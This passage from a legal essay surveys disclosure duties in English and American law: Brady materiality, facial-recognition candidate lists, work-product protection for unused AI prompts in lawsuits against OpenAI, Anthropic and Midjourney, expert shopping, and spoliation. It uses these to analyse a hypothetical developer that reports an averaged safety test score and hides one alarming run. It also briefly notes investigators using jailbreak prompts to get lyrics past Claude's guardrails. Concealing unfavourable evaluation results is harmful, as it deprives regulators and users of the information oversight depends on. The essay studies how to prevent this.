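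English criminal law sets a low threshold for disclosure. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must disclose, without being asked, any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" its case or of assisting the accused. The original Act relied partly on the prosecutor's opinion of what might undermine the case. Parliament adopted the present wording in 2003, so a prosecutor can no longer justify withholding material by saying they sincerely thought it unimportant.

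The English test differs from *Bagley* because of the word "capable". A prosecutor in England has to consider whether the defence could use the material, but doesn't have to work out whether it would succeed. The score of 66 easily meets this test. The eleven scores of 30 don't, because they support the developer's claim, and English prosecutors have no duty to disclose material that is neutral or harms the accused.

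But the defence also gets a schedule of the relevant material that the investigators hold and the prosecution doesn't plan to use, apart from sensitive items. With a similar schedule, the regulator would see that there had been twelve runs even if it received the details of only one. The accused can then explain the defence in a written statement, and the prosecutor must review the unused material again in light of it. This second review addresses the problem honest prosecutors have, because they now know what the other side intends to argue. A regulator could likewise tell the developer which kinds of attack worried it most and ask for another search of the results.

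The English system still depends on someone finding the evidence and recognising its importance. In December 2017 the trial of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape, collapsed in London after the police handed over tens of thousands of messages from the complainant's phone, which they had held for months. Some of the messages undermined the accusation. The law already required disclosure, so a broader test of materiality would not have helped Allan.

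### Evidence that nobody has read

The police in Kyles's case knew what the witnesses had told them. Investigators now seize whole hard drives and email accounts, so they may hold a message that would clear the accused but that none of them has opened. Hartline and colleagues find that American courts have not settled whether failing to disclose such a message violates the Brady rule.

*Kyles* requires prosecutors to learn of favourable evidence "known" to others working on the case. Read literally, "known" excludes a file that nobody has read, and legal reference works often describe the duty as covering what the government both possesses and knows about. Prosecutors can also argue that they cannot be certain of finding every useful file among millions, and that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches may forbid them from searching data outside a warrant's terms.

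Hartline and colleagues argue for strict liability, which would make the prosecution responsible for any Brady evidence under its control, even if nobody on its side knew or had reason to suspect that it existed. They note that courts have steadily extended the duty to disclose since 1963 and already treat accidental suppression as a breach. The state may also hold the only copy of the evidence, in which case even the most diligent defence lawyer couldn't find it elsewhere.

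Their strongest reason is that the way prosecutors search can miss favourable evidence. In a common type of review software, a person marks a document as relevant, and the program then suggests others that resemble it. Evidence of guilt often shares names, dates and code words, so each find leads to more. Favourable evidence may share none of these. For example, an email that proves an alibi might come from another year and involve different people. A prosecutor who looks for evidence of guilt and stops when the useful results run out may never see that email.

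Hartline and colleagues simulated this on artificial data and found that, for some arrangements of the evidence, separate searches for evidence of guilt and for favourable evidence worked better than a single search for both. They used no real case files or commercial software. They also don't estimate how often the problem occurs, but their argument about incentives holds even if it is rare. If prosecutors answer only for what they know, a narrow search reduces their legal risk, and strict liability would give them a reason to search properly.

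Strict liability would matter only where the missing file made a different verdict reasonably probable, because the evidence would still have to be material. In those cases, an innocent mistake harms the accused as much as a deliberate one, though the rule may seem harsh on a prosecutor who searched carefully and missed one file.

The same gap could easily arise in AI testing. Suppose a program runs the network test twelve times and puts the average into the report, and no employee opens the file of individual scores. The developer holds the 66 but doesn't know about it. Under a rule limited to known evidence, it has nothing to disclose, and checking the file would have left it worse off legally. The American ethics rule also covers only evidence the prosecutor knows of. English law addresses part of the problem earlier by requiring investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry,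 including those that point away from the suspect. A developer could very easily meet a duty to look when the evidence is twelve scores in one file.

### The other faces on the list

Courts have already had to decide whether people can see the candidates that a machine produced and its operator rejected. When police run a photograph through facial-recognition software, the program compares it with a database and returns a list of possible matches, ranked by similarity score. An analyst usually passes one of them to the detectives. This is close to best-of-n, with a person making the final choice.

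In September 2015 two undercover detectives in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. One of them photographed him while pretending to take a phone call. *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* (Goldberg, 2021) describes how a police analyst ran one of the photographs through a face recognition program, got several possible matches and sent the detectives only the first, a man named Willie Lynch, and his criminal history. The program had given Lynch one star for confidence and the other four candidates none, according to Criminal Legal News, and the analyst didn't know how many stars were possible.

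Lynch said the police had the wrong man. The prosecution relied on the two detectives, who testified that they recognised him. His lawyer learned only eight days before the trial that the police had used facial recognition, the ABA Journal reports, and the state refused to hand over the other photographs. The jury convicted Lynch and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court applied the *Bagley* test and rejected Lynch's claim. It reasoned that he couldn't argue that one of the other candidates might have been the seller, because he couldn't show that they resembled him. Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches* reports that the court also cited his former lawyer's reluctance to call the analyst as a witness. The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case for lack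 of jurisdiction.

Goldberg objects that Lynch couldn't describe the photographs because the state wouldn't let him see them. The appeals court may have been right about the verdict, since two detectives had met the seller face to face and the jury could compare their photographs with Lynch himself. But it made Lynch prove the importance of evidence that only the state could examine. If the regulator in the twelve-run example complained about the missing scores, the developer could likewise answer that the regulator hadn't shown that any of them was high.

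A facial recognition program may fill its list whether or not the right person is in the database, so being listed is weak evidence against any of the faces, including the top one. Goldberg cites a 2016 figure from the FBI, whose system included the right person in a list of fifty only 86% of the time, so about one list in seven contained only innocent people. The FBI has since planned a move to software with a claimed accuracy above 99%. The Jacksonville search used a blurry photograph taken from the side. A jury that knew this, and knew about the single star, might have wondered how much the analyst's choice had influenced the detectives.

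The New Jersey Appellate Division reached a different result five years later in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The case concerned a robbery in which a man hit a shop employee with a pistol and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective took a new still, ran another search and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked his photograph from a set of six.

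Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, and the prosecution gave them two, which included the top ten candidates from each search in New York, with their scores. The other eleven included the software's name, source code and error rates, any edited versions of the photograph, and details of the database and the analyst. Arteaga had what Lynch had wanted, but without the other items he couldn't tell how reliable the candidate lists were.

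The trial judge refused the request because the software had only supplied a photograph, and the case against Arteaga rested on the two witnesses. The appeals court disagreed. If the software had picked the wrong man, none of the six photographs the police showed the witnesses was of the robber, and a witness can easily choose the person who looks most like the robber. The software's other candidates might also have included the real robber.

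The prosecution objected that it was "purely speculative" whether the material would help Arteaga. The New Jersey Appellate Division replied that neither the defence nor the judges could know without seeing it, which is almost the same argument that had failed in Florida. The court ordered the prosecution to hand over all eleven items, but left the trial judge free to inspect them privately first or to restrict their use.

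The court also had to decide whether the prosecution was responsible for evidence held by the New York police. New Jersey courts had earlier ruled that prosecutors need not produce repair records kept by the private company that maintained a breath-testing machine. But the New York police unit had searched on the prosecution's behalf, so it counted as part of the prosecution's team. By the same logic, a developer who pays a contractor to test a model would be responsible for disclosing what the contractor found.

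In *State v. Tybear Miles*, a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court upheld much of this ruling in June 2026 but narrowed it (Fasciale, 2026). Miles faced a murder charge over a shooting in Jersey City. An informant recognised a man in footage from a nearby street as "Fat Daddy" and gave the police his Instagram name. An officer ran a photograph from that account through facial-recognition software and reported "a positive match" with Miles. No camera had recorded the shooting, and nobody had identified Miles as the gunman.

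The prosecution produced the results of two searches. In one, the top five results were all photographs of Miles. In the other, he ranked eighth out of ten. An overseer who saw only the first search would think the identification was strong, and one who saw only the second would wonder why the police had chosen him. The state police had no record of either search, so it isn't clear who ran them or which one the officer relied on.

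In a January 2026 brief, the State of New Jersey (2026) pointed out that Miles already had the police report, the Instagram photograph and the list of candidates. The court decided that he needed more, and required the prosecution to identify the software, its version, its operator and its database, give its known error rates, and explain how the police had used it, including any changes to the photograph. The court thought this information could help Miles challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and argue that someone else was guilty.

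The court refused to treat the thirteen items from Arteaga's case as a checklist. A party that wants to protect trade secrets such as source code must first show good cause. The defence must then show a particular need for the secrets, supported where possible by an expert. The judge also considers whether an order limiting their use would protect the owner. Miles's lawyer admitted not knowing whether the source code would be useful, so the court left that question for later.

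In *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, summarises the decision as requiring disclosure of any use of the technology in criminal cases. The court was a little more cautious, ruling on the facts of Miles's case and adding that this basic information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most others.

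The Florida and New Jersey courts applied different rules at different stages of a case. Lynch had already been convicted, so he had to show that the missing photographs would probably have affected the verdict. Arteaga and Miles made their requests before trial, and New Jersey gives defendants broad access to relevant material, so no court had to guess what a jury would have done. Under the New Jersey approach, the developer with twelve test runs would have to give the regulator all twelve scores and identify the test and settings it used. It could withhold the model's internal workings and other trade secrets until the regulator showed a particular need for them.

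## Must a party reveal failed tests, rejected experts and drafts?

Arteaga and Miles wanted evidence that the police had gathered. In a civil case, the discarded tests may belong to a private lawyer who ran them while preparing to sue, and American law protects that lawyer's files much more strongly. Many of the recent disputes are about AI, and in these the developers want to see somebody else's failed tests, rather than being asked for their own.

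### The prompts that didn't work

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their complaint included an exhibit of prompts asking ChatGPT to summarise the books and the accurate summaries it gave. According to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), OpenAI asked for all the prompts and outputs from the authors' testing, including those that didn't support their claims. The authors offered only the full conversations behind the examples in the exhibit.

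Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors in June 2024 to hand over everything, including the account settings. eDiscovery Today, a legal news site, quotes his reasons. The authors had called the failures irrelevant because they didn't plan to use them, but Illman found them "plainly relevant" to OpenAI's defence, since OpenAI needed them to understand and challenge the successes. The authors had also suggested that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself, but Illman thought OpenAI couldn't reproduce their results without the settings and the exact wording of the failed prompts. He also thought the authors had given up the right to keep the rest of their results private by putting a large share of them into the complaint.

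In August 2024 District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed that order. The two judges disagreed mainly about whether a failed prompt is a fact or a lawyer's opinion.

### What lawyers may keep to themselves

The protection for work product goes back to *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank, the owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors, and the lawyer for a dead crewman's family wanted the notes. The US Supreme Court refused to compel their disclosure. *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (Gelbach, 2014) summarises the Court's reasoning that if opponents could collect whatever a lawyer prepares, lawyers would prepare less diligently and their clients would suffer. A lawyer who expected every failed prompt to reach OpenAI would have a good reason to stop testing after the first success.

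The protection depends on the type of work product. Inside Class Actions, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that an opponent can get fact work product by showing that they have a substantial need for it and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. An example would be a photograph of a crash site that has since changed. Opinion work product, such as a lawyer's note on which witness the jury will believe, has almost complete protection.

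A party can also lose the protection by revealing the helpful part of the material and hiding the rest, which courts describe as using it as both a sword and a shield. A party that reveals some facts may have to reveal others on the same subject, but a lawyer's opinions become available only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue in the case and the opponent's need is compelling.

Illman had treated the failed prompts and settings as bare facts. Martínez-Olguín held that this was a legal error, because lawyers had written the queries and the wording revealed how they thought ChatGPT should be questioned. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* adds that OpenAI hadn't shown a compelling need or that the lawyers' thinking was at issue.

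This seems right about some of the material the authors withheld and doubtful about the rest. A carefully worded prompt reveals something of a lawyer's strategy. An output in which ChatGPT gets the plot of a novel wrong reveals much less, and the number of failed attempts reveals almost nothing.

### Numerator and denominator

A later case in the same court distinguished between them. A group of music publishers sued Anthropic, claiming that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and the model reproduced them for users. The publishers handed over the 4,659 prompts and outputs they had relied on, but Anthropic also wanted the ones they hadn't. The complaint suggested that it was easy to get lyrics out of Claude, and Anthropic argued that this claim would fail if each success had taken hundreds of attempts.

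In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay* and refused Anthropic's demand for every unused prompt. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) accepts that the publishers had lost some protection by using part of their results, but finds the demand far too broad. The publishers had so far cited their results only as examples. Anthropic could ask again for specific facts once it knew what the publishers meant to prove.

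By October the publishers' plans were clearer. They intended to show that Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics, had failed when their investigators tested them. Van Keulen ruled that if they presented evidence of the guardrails failing some number of times, Anthropic must in fairness be able to find out how often they had not failed. The parties' *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes the three figures she required for the publishers' prompts within a random sample of 5 million Claude conversations:

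- how many prompts there were;
- how many produced song lyrics;
- how many set off the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics.

The parties then argued over a second set of about 15,000 conversations, which Anthropic had found by searching for the songs in the case. The publishers objected that figures from this set could mislead because it was not a random sample. The objection has merit, since a success rate among conversations chosen for mentioning lyrics is weak evidence about ordinary use. But Anthropic replied that the publishers could explain this at trial, which is a better answer to a misleading number than hiding it. Van Keulen ordered the counts in November. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025) reports that she also barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about them in depositions (sworn questioning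 before trial).

In December, Van Keulen required the publishers to disclose more than a count. They planned to call an investigator and some of their own staff to testify that they had got lyrics from Claude, despite the guardrails, with prompts that anyone could write. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) explains that, to cross-examine these witnesses, Anthropic would need to compare the successful prompts with the unsuccessful ones. It would also need to know whether the witnesses had used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Van Keulen therefore ordered the publishers to produce every prompt that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the lawsuit began, along with the outputs, including failures. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quotes a passage extending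 this to prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to those witnesses. The lawyers' other prompts stayed protected.

Anthropic got only numbers from the investigation before the lawsuit. The publishers said they would use that investigation mainly to show that getting lyrics was easy and that Anthropic had infringed knowingly, and van Keulen thought the ratio of successes to failures would allow a fair challenge. She reasoned that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was entitled to the denominator.

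She also made the publishers break the denominator down into clear successes, disputed results (including lyrics that Claude had allegedly made up), guardrail refusals and other harmless answers. Without this breakdown, they could have counted every disputed result as a success.

As with the agents' regressions, the number of attempts doesn't show how similar they were. Van Keulen required disclosure of the prompts themselves only where a witness's testimony depended on what the witness had tried.

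### Disney's unused images

Disney and other studios sued Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, for copying their characters. The studios agreed to disclose the prompts behind the images in their complaints, along with the other images Midjourney had produced from those prompts, but refused to disclose the prompts whose images they had decided not to use.

Midjourney argued that withholding the unused prompts would let the studios pass off images they had engineered as typical of what its customers make. In June 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin sided with the studios. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used that didn't*, reports that he treated the unused prompts as opinion work product. He also thought they mattered little in a case about tens of millions of subscribers' prompts, which the parties planned to sample.

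The sampling explains much of the difference from the publishers' case. If a court can measure how often ordinary customers get infringing images, the number of attempts behind the lawyers' examples matters less. But a sample of what customers asked for doesn't show how hard it is to get past the safeguards on purpose. Tushnet complains that the ruling makes that largely impossible to find out, and suggests, as a partial remedy, that the plaintiff should have to do more to prove the safeguards failed if the developer shows that it tried to block infringing images. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Disney disclosed how many prompts it had needed.

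Midjourney also argued that the studios had lost work-product protection by typing their prompts into its own service, whose terms make prompts public by default. Richlin answered that a party loses it only by acting inconsistently with the adversary system, and that investigating before a lawsuit isn't inconsistent with that system. But he noted that nothing stopped Midjourney from looking into prompts that the studios and their lawyers had submitted. So Midjourney may have the discarded prompts on its own servers, and its main difficulty may be working out which accounts the lawyers used.

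Midjourney has asked a district judge to review the order. Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026) describes a challenge to the limits on discovery about the studios' own AI training, not to the ruling on unused prompts. OpenAI is seeking similar discovery from the New York Times. In March 2026 it asked for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit of copied articles in the newspaper's complaint, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

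### When the person prompting isn't a lawyer

People also use AI to prepare their cases, and their chats may record theories they tried and dropped. Courts have looked at who wrote the prompts and why. In February 2026 a federal court in New York held that Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had no protection for reports he had written with Claude. Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI* stresses that no lawyer had directed him to write them. The firm also describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case in which a magistrate judge refused to make a plaintiff hand over everything about her use of AI in preparing the case. The judge reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person to whom she had revealed her thoughts.

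Later rulings have mostly followed the Michigan approach. Charlotin's database of such decisions, *AI Discovery*, lists two from spring 2026 in which federal courts accepted that people without lawyers can have work-product protection for their AI use. In June, a Texas business court protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations after the judge read them privately (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). Private review lets a judge check a claim of privilege without showing the material to the opponent.

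Expert witnesses have less protection because they offer their conclusions as evidence. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the historian Naomi Oreskes used AI to narrow down Shell's documents before writing an expert report for the environmental group suing the company. Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to produce them because the way an expert selects material is part of the expert's method. Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* explains that if the prompts determined which documents Oreskes saw, nobody could properly test her opinion without knowing how those documents were selected.

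The group said that Oreskes had used only search terms, which it had already disclosed. But her assistant's sworn statement mentioned prompts. Farrish didn't try to settle which was true. He told the group to search diligently and, if it found nothing more, to confirm this in a signed answer. He warned that the court could penalise the group if the answer proved false. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts Generated by an Expert Are Discoverable, Court Rules* (2026) has the details. The group objected, and the district court suspended the order while it considered the objection, according to an update to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026).

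### Experts who never reach the courtroom

Under American rules, an expert who will testify normally writes a report giving their opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts and data they considered. The other side can also question the expert under oath before the trial. Since 2010, however, the rules have protected most drafts of the report and many of the expert's communications with the lawyers. An expert can therefore write in a draft that a product is "probably safe", discuss the draft with the lawyer, and then file a report calling the product "safe". The other side will usually never see the draft.

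The rule-makers protected drafts because, when drafts were open to discovery, experts avoided writing anything down and lawyers hired a second, private expert to talk to freely. The protection reduced costs and made the work more candid, but it also made it harder to find out how much the lawyer had shaped the expert's opinion.

An expert whom a party hires but doesn't call has much stronger protection. Under Rule 26(b)(4)(D), the opponent normally can't discover what that expert knows or thinks without showing exceptional circumstances, such as having no practical way to get the same information elsewhere. Court-ordered medical examinations are treated separately. Gelbach notes that a federal court in Louisiana held in 1990 that shopping for a favourable expert was an exceptional circumstance, and that one in Alabama rejected this view ten years later. Courts also disagree about whether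 the opponent may learn even the names of these experts. A party who consults five experts and calls only the fifth can therefore often present that one as if there had been no others.

### The English price for a second opinion

English courts also protect reports written for litigation, but they can discourage shopping for experts. A party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court can attach conditions to that permission.

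In *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011), a man injured at work sued the pub company that employed him. Before suing, he had named several possible medical experts to the company, as the procedure for such claims encourages, and one of them had examined him and written a report. He then began the case with a report from a different expert, and the company asked to see the first report.

The Court of Appeal held that the first report was still privileged, so nobody could force him to reveal it. But the court could make revealing it a condition of using the second expert, and it did.

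Requiring a claimant who changes experts to disclose the first report works better than banning the change. People change experts for innocent reasons, such as the first one writing badly or becoming too busy. Disclosure does little harm to a claimant with such a reason, but it prevents a claimant from hiding an unfavourable opinion. The court also left some room for private advice. Judges will usually not impose the condition if someone consulted the expert at their own expense before the two sides began dealing with each other over the claim.

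The company knew about the first expert only because the claimant had named that expert. If the claimant had privately consulted ten experts and named only the one he liked, the court would have had nothing to attach a condition to.

English patent cases apply a similar idea to experiments. A company that wants to prove a chemical process gives a certain result may try several versions in the laboratory before it runs one for the court. In *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006), the High Court treated reliance on an experiment as giving up privilege in the preparatory experiments that led to it, so the other side could inspect them. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* did something very similar when they tried prompts until they had good examples, but the American court reached nearly the opposite result.

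A criminal case shows the damage hidden test results can do. In 1974 an English jury convicted Judith Ward of three bombings, one of which killed twelve people on a coach carrying soldiers and their families. Government scientists had testified that they found traces of the explosive nitroglycerine on her and her belongings. She spent about 18 years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1992, in a judgment usually cited as *R v Ward* (1993).

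The court found that senior government scientists had deliberately withheld results that might have helped the defence, including tests suggesting that a dye in boot polish could be mistaken for nitroglycerine. They had come to see their job as helping the police. Ward's confessions were also unreliable, and the police and prosecutors had withheld other evidence, so withholding the tests was not the only reason for the miscarriage of justice. But without the boot polish results, Ward's lawyers had little chance of offering an innocent explanation for the traces. The court ruled that prosecutors must disclose such results without waiting for a request.

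### Hiring experts until one agrees

Gelbach, a law professor, uses the term "expert mining" for consulting many experts and showing the best one. His example is a lawsuit over whether some soil is contaminated. Each expert runs one test and reports the result honestly. The test wrongly finds contamination in clean soil 5% of the time and misses it in contaminated soil 25% of the time.

Rules of evidence discourage a single expert from repeating a test until it gives the answer the lawyer wants. The opponent can question the expert about the earlier tests and ask the judge to exclude the result. But the lawyer can get the same effect by hiring one expert after another, each of whom can truthfully swear that they ran only one test.

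The cost depends on which side the lawyer is on. The averages below follow from Gelbach's error rates, assuming that the results are independent.

| Who is hiring | Experts needed if the soil is clean | Experts needed if it is contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, who wants a finding of contamination | 20 | 1.3 |
| Defendant, who wants a finding of clean soil | 1.1 | 4 |

A defendant with a bad case needs only about four experts to get a favorable result, while a plaintiff with a bad case needs about twenty. Gelbach concludes that mining experts this way is usually cheaper for the side that doesn't have to prove its case, because scientists normally design their tests to avoid false alarms, even if that means more misses.

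If enough money is at stake, each side does best to keep hiring experts until it finds a helpful one, whatever the other side does. The jury then always hears one expert for each side, whether or not the soil is clean, so the expert evidence is worthless, even though both experts are honest and both sides have paid a lot for it.

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, had suggested making lawyers name every expert they approached. In Gelbach's example, the plaintiff might call the first expert it hired and the defendant its fourth. The jury would ordinarily see one expert on each side, and the evidence would look evenly balanced. If it also knew how many experts each side had hired, and each side stopped at its first favourable result, it could work out that four of the five tests had found contamination, which would favour contamination by more than 13,000 to 1.

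### Where the number falls short

Disclosing the number doesn't always stop the mining. In a second example, Gelbach lowers the share of missed contamination to 20% and assumes the jury initially thinks contamination is as likely as not. Suppose the plaintiff's first expert finds the soil clean. A jury that learned only this result should put the chance of contamination at 17%. If the plaintiff then hires a second expert who finds contamination, and discloses both results, the chance rises to 77%. The positive result outweighs the negative one because a test that rarely gives false alarms is more likely to miss real contamination than to report contamination that isn't there.

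The second expert has only about an 18% chance of disagreeing with the first. But a civil plaintiff wins by showing that its claim is more likely than not, so this is about an 18% chance of turning a losing case into a winning one. With a large sum at stake, that could easily be worth a second fee.

That may not be a problem, because a jury that knows about both tests and understands the error rates has more information than one test would give it. Gelbach argues that the harm under the present rules comes from hiding the number of experts, not from hiring several. He is unsure whether a court that already requires disclosure should also exclude every expert after the first. Exclusion would end mining and save money, and a jury could reasonably infer that a party with no expert had consulted one and disliked the answer. But it would punish a party whose first expert was a poor speaker. He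 suggests a softer rule, in which the court presumes that a later expert is the product of mining but lets the party prove otherwise.

Disclosing only the number of experts can also be unfair. A party might hire three experts who all reach the same conclusion and call only the clearest speaker to testify, yet the opponent could make the other two sound like failures. Gelbach would let the judge read the reports privately and then forbid such questions. He also offers the option of disclosing the unused reports, with parts unrelated to the mining removed.

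This would be difficult to enforce, because opponents would rarely learn of an expert left off the list. Gelbach relies on professional norms and on heavy penalties for lawyers who get caught. He points out that much of discovery already depends on trust.

### Experts chosen by someone else

In *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* (2014), Robertson replied that a competent lawyer rarely needs to hire expert after expert, because the lawyer can usually predict an expert's conclusion from their reputation, publications and past testimony. In a study Robertson cites, only 21% of doctors who often testified about birth injuries to the brain came close to working equally for plaintiffs and defendants. A lawyer who picks from the other 79% can get the desired opinion on the first try and truthfully report having consulted one expert.

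Hiring experts is also expensive, because each new one needs many paid hours to learn the case, whereas an expert can repeat a soil test for almost nothing. Robertson therefore thinks Gelbach's comparison with repeated testing fits few real lawsuits. The comparison fits AI testing much better, since running a model again is cheap and the result is hard to predict.

Robertson's proposal is to take the choice of expert away from the lawyer:

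1. A party pays an intermediary for an opinion.
2. The intermediary picks an expert, for example at random from a list of qualified people.
3. The expert studies the case without knowing which side is paying.
4. If the party dislikes the opinion, it can keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert or settle.
5. If the party uses the opinion in court, it must disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question.

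The choice in the fourth step attracts litigants because it makes asking for a blinded opinion low-risk. The fifth step stops them from mining for a favorable opinion within the scheme. Robertson also reports laboratory experiments in which mock jurors found blinded experts more credible, which gives a party with a good case a reason to pay for one. He argues that the rules would not need to change, because under the usual principles of waiver, a party that presents an expert as unbiased already gives up protection for the other opinions.

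Gelbach objected that a party might still hire a second blinded expert after an unfavourable first opinion, since two conflicting opinions don't necessarily cancel out. Robertson accepts the arithmetic but doubts that it applies often. Nobody knows how often a doctor giving an opinion on negligence is wrong in each direction, and jurors would probably treat one opinion on each side as cancelling out. A party with an unfavourable first opinion would do better to hide it and hire a friendly expert in the ordinary way.

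That is convincing as a prediction, but it also shows the scheme's weak point. A party that receives an unfavourable blinded opinion can still withhold it and put a hand-picked expert before the jury. Robertson expects the other side to obtain a favourable blinded opinion in those cases, which would be more persuasive than the hand-picked expert's. That works only if the other side can pay for one and the jury knows that the first party could have asked for a blinded expert too.

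## What happens in law when evidence is withheld or destroyed?

A party that chooses its experts in private can also choose which records to keep. Courts have powers to counter this, which apply from when a lawsuit becomes likely until well after the verdict. These powers are much more effective against a party that disobeys a clear order than against one that quietly lets a file disappear.

Suppose the developer with twelve test runs sells its model, the model damages a customer's network, and the customer sues. The customer's lawyers want all twelve scores, including the 66.

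### From the first warning to the verdict

The duty to preserve evidence can begin before the lawsuit does. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York held that the duty arises once a party knows that evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. From then on the party must suspend its routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. Spoliation means destroying, altering or failing to keep evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. If the developer deleted the scores in a monthly clean-up before anything had gone wrong, it probably had no such duty.

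Somebody has to vouch for what the developer hands over. Under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer signs each disclosure to certify that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, it is complete and correct. If a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

In a patent case against Broadcom, the chip company Qualcomm falsely denied having taken part in an industry group while the group was writing a video standard. Evidence of its involvement emerged only near the end of the trial in 2007, when one of its witnesses admitted under cross-examination that she had received emails from the group. The emails might have stayed hidden if Broadcom's lawyer had not asked the right question. Qualcomm later found more than 46,000 documents that it should have produced, and a magistrate judge ordered it to pay about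 $8.5 million. She also penalised six of its outside lawyers, but lifted those penalties in 2010 after finding that they hadn't acted in bad faith.

A party that fails to list and describe the documents it withholds as privileged may lose the privilege. But that party writes the descriptions itself, and one as vague as "email to counsel about testing" gives an opponent little to challenge. The developer couldn't make the twelve scores privileged by emailing them to its lawyer, because the privilege covers communications between client and lawyer, not the underlying facts.

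A judge who doubts a description can read the document privately. In *Pennsylvania v. Ritchie* (1987), a man accused of abusing his daughter wanted a child-protection agency's confidential file. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge should search it for material evidence, but that the defence lawyer had no right to. This protects other people's privacy, but the judge has to recognise what would help the defence while knowing it less well than the lawyer does. A judge also cannot read millions of documents.

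If the developer still refuses, the customer can ask for an order to produce the scores. If the developer disobeys the order, Rule 37(b) allows a judge to treat a disputed fact as proved, bar the developer from arguing a point, or decide the whole case against it. Rule 37(c) normally stops a party from using evidence that it failed to disclose, which hurts a party that hid a document helpful to its own case. The developer never wanted to use the 66, so excluding it would help the developer, while treating it as proved that the model was dangerous would hurt the developer's case.

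The loser of a federal civil case generally has a year after judgment to ask the court to set it aside because of the other side's misconduct. In criminal cases, a Brady violation usually leads to a new trial, sometimes decades later.

### Lost data and the intent to deprive

If the developer has destroyed the scores, a court order can't recover them. The customer's lawyers would then want an adverse inference, which is a finding that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost or withheld it. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether negligence could justify one. An article in the journal Judicature, *Rule 37(e)* (2015), lists five that had accepted negligence as sufficient in at least some circumstances. In December 2015, a revised Rule 37(e) ruled out negligence as sufficient grounds for electronic data, but it did not change the law on physical evidence.

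Under the revised rule, a judge works through these questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or expected?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore the data or replace it from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
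5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then can the judge presume that the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case.

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the inquiry ends. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) adds that the rule doesn't create a duty to preserve evidence. That duty still comes from earlier court decisions such as *Fujitsu*.

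The rule's drafters required intent for two reasons. Their official commentary, which the blog e-Discovery Team reproduces, explains that standards had differed between circuits while the volume of data kept growing, so cautious companies spent too much on keeping everything. The drafters also reasoned that someone who destroys a document on purpose probably thinks it is harmful, whereas someone who loses one by accident may just as easily have lost something helpful. Telling a jury to assume the worst about an accidental loss could then give the other side a better case than the missing data would have.

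The argument from logic is sound when the judge knows that the loss was an accident, but weaker when nobody can tell. Suppose that one company in ten loses its test logs by accident, whatever they contain, and that half of those still holding damaging logs delete them deliberately. Logs then go missing in 10% of harmless cases and 55% of damaging ones, so a log is 5.5 times as likely to go missing if it is damaging, even if nobody can prove intent in any single case. A judge rarely knows such rates, and drawing the inference could ruin a company that had only been unlucky. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model isn't punishing anyone, and could reasonably ask the company to repeat the test.

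### The clothes that nobody refrigerated

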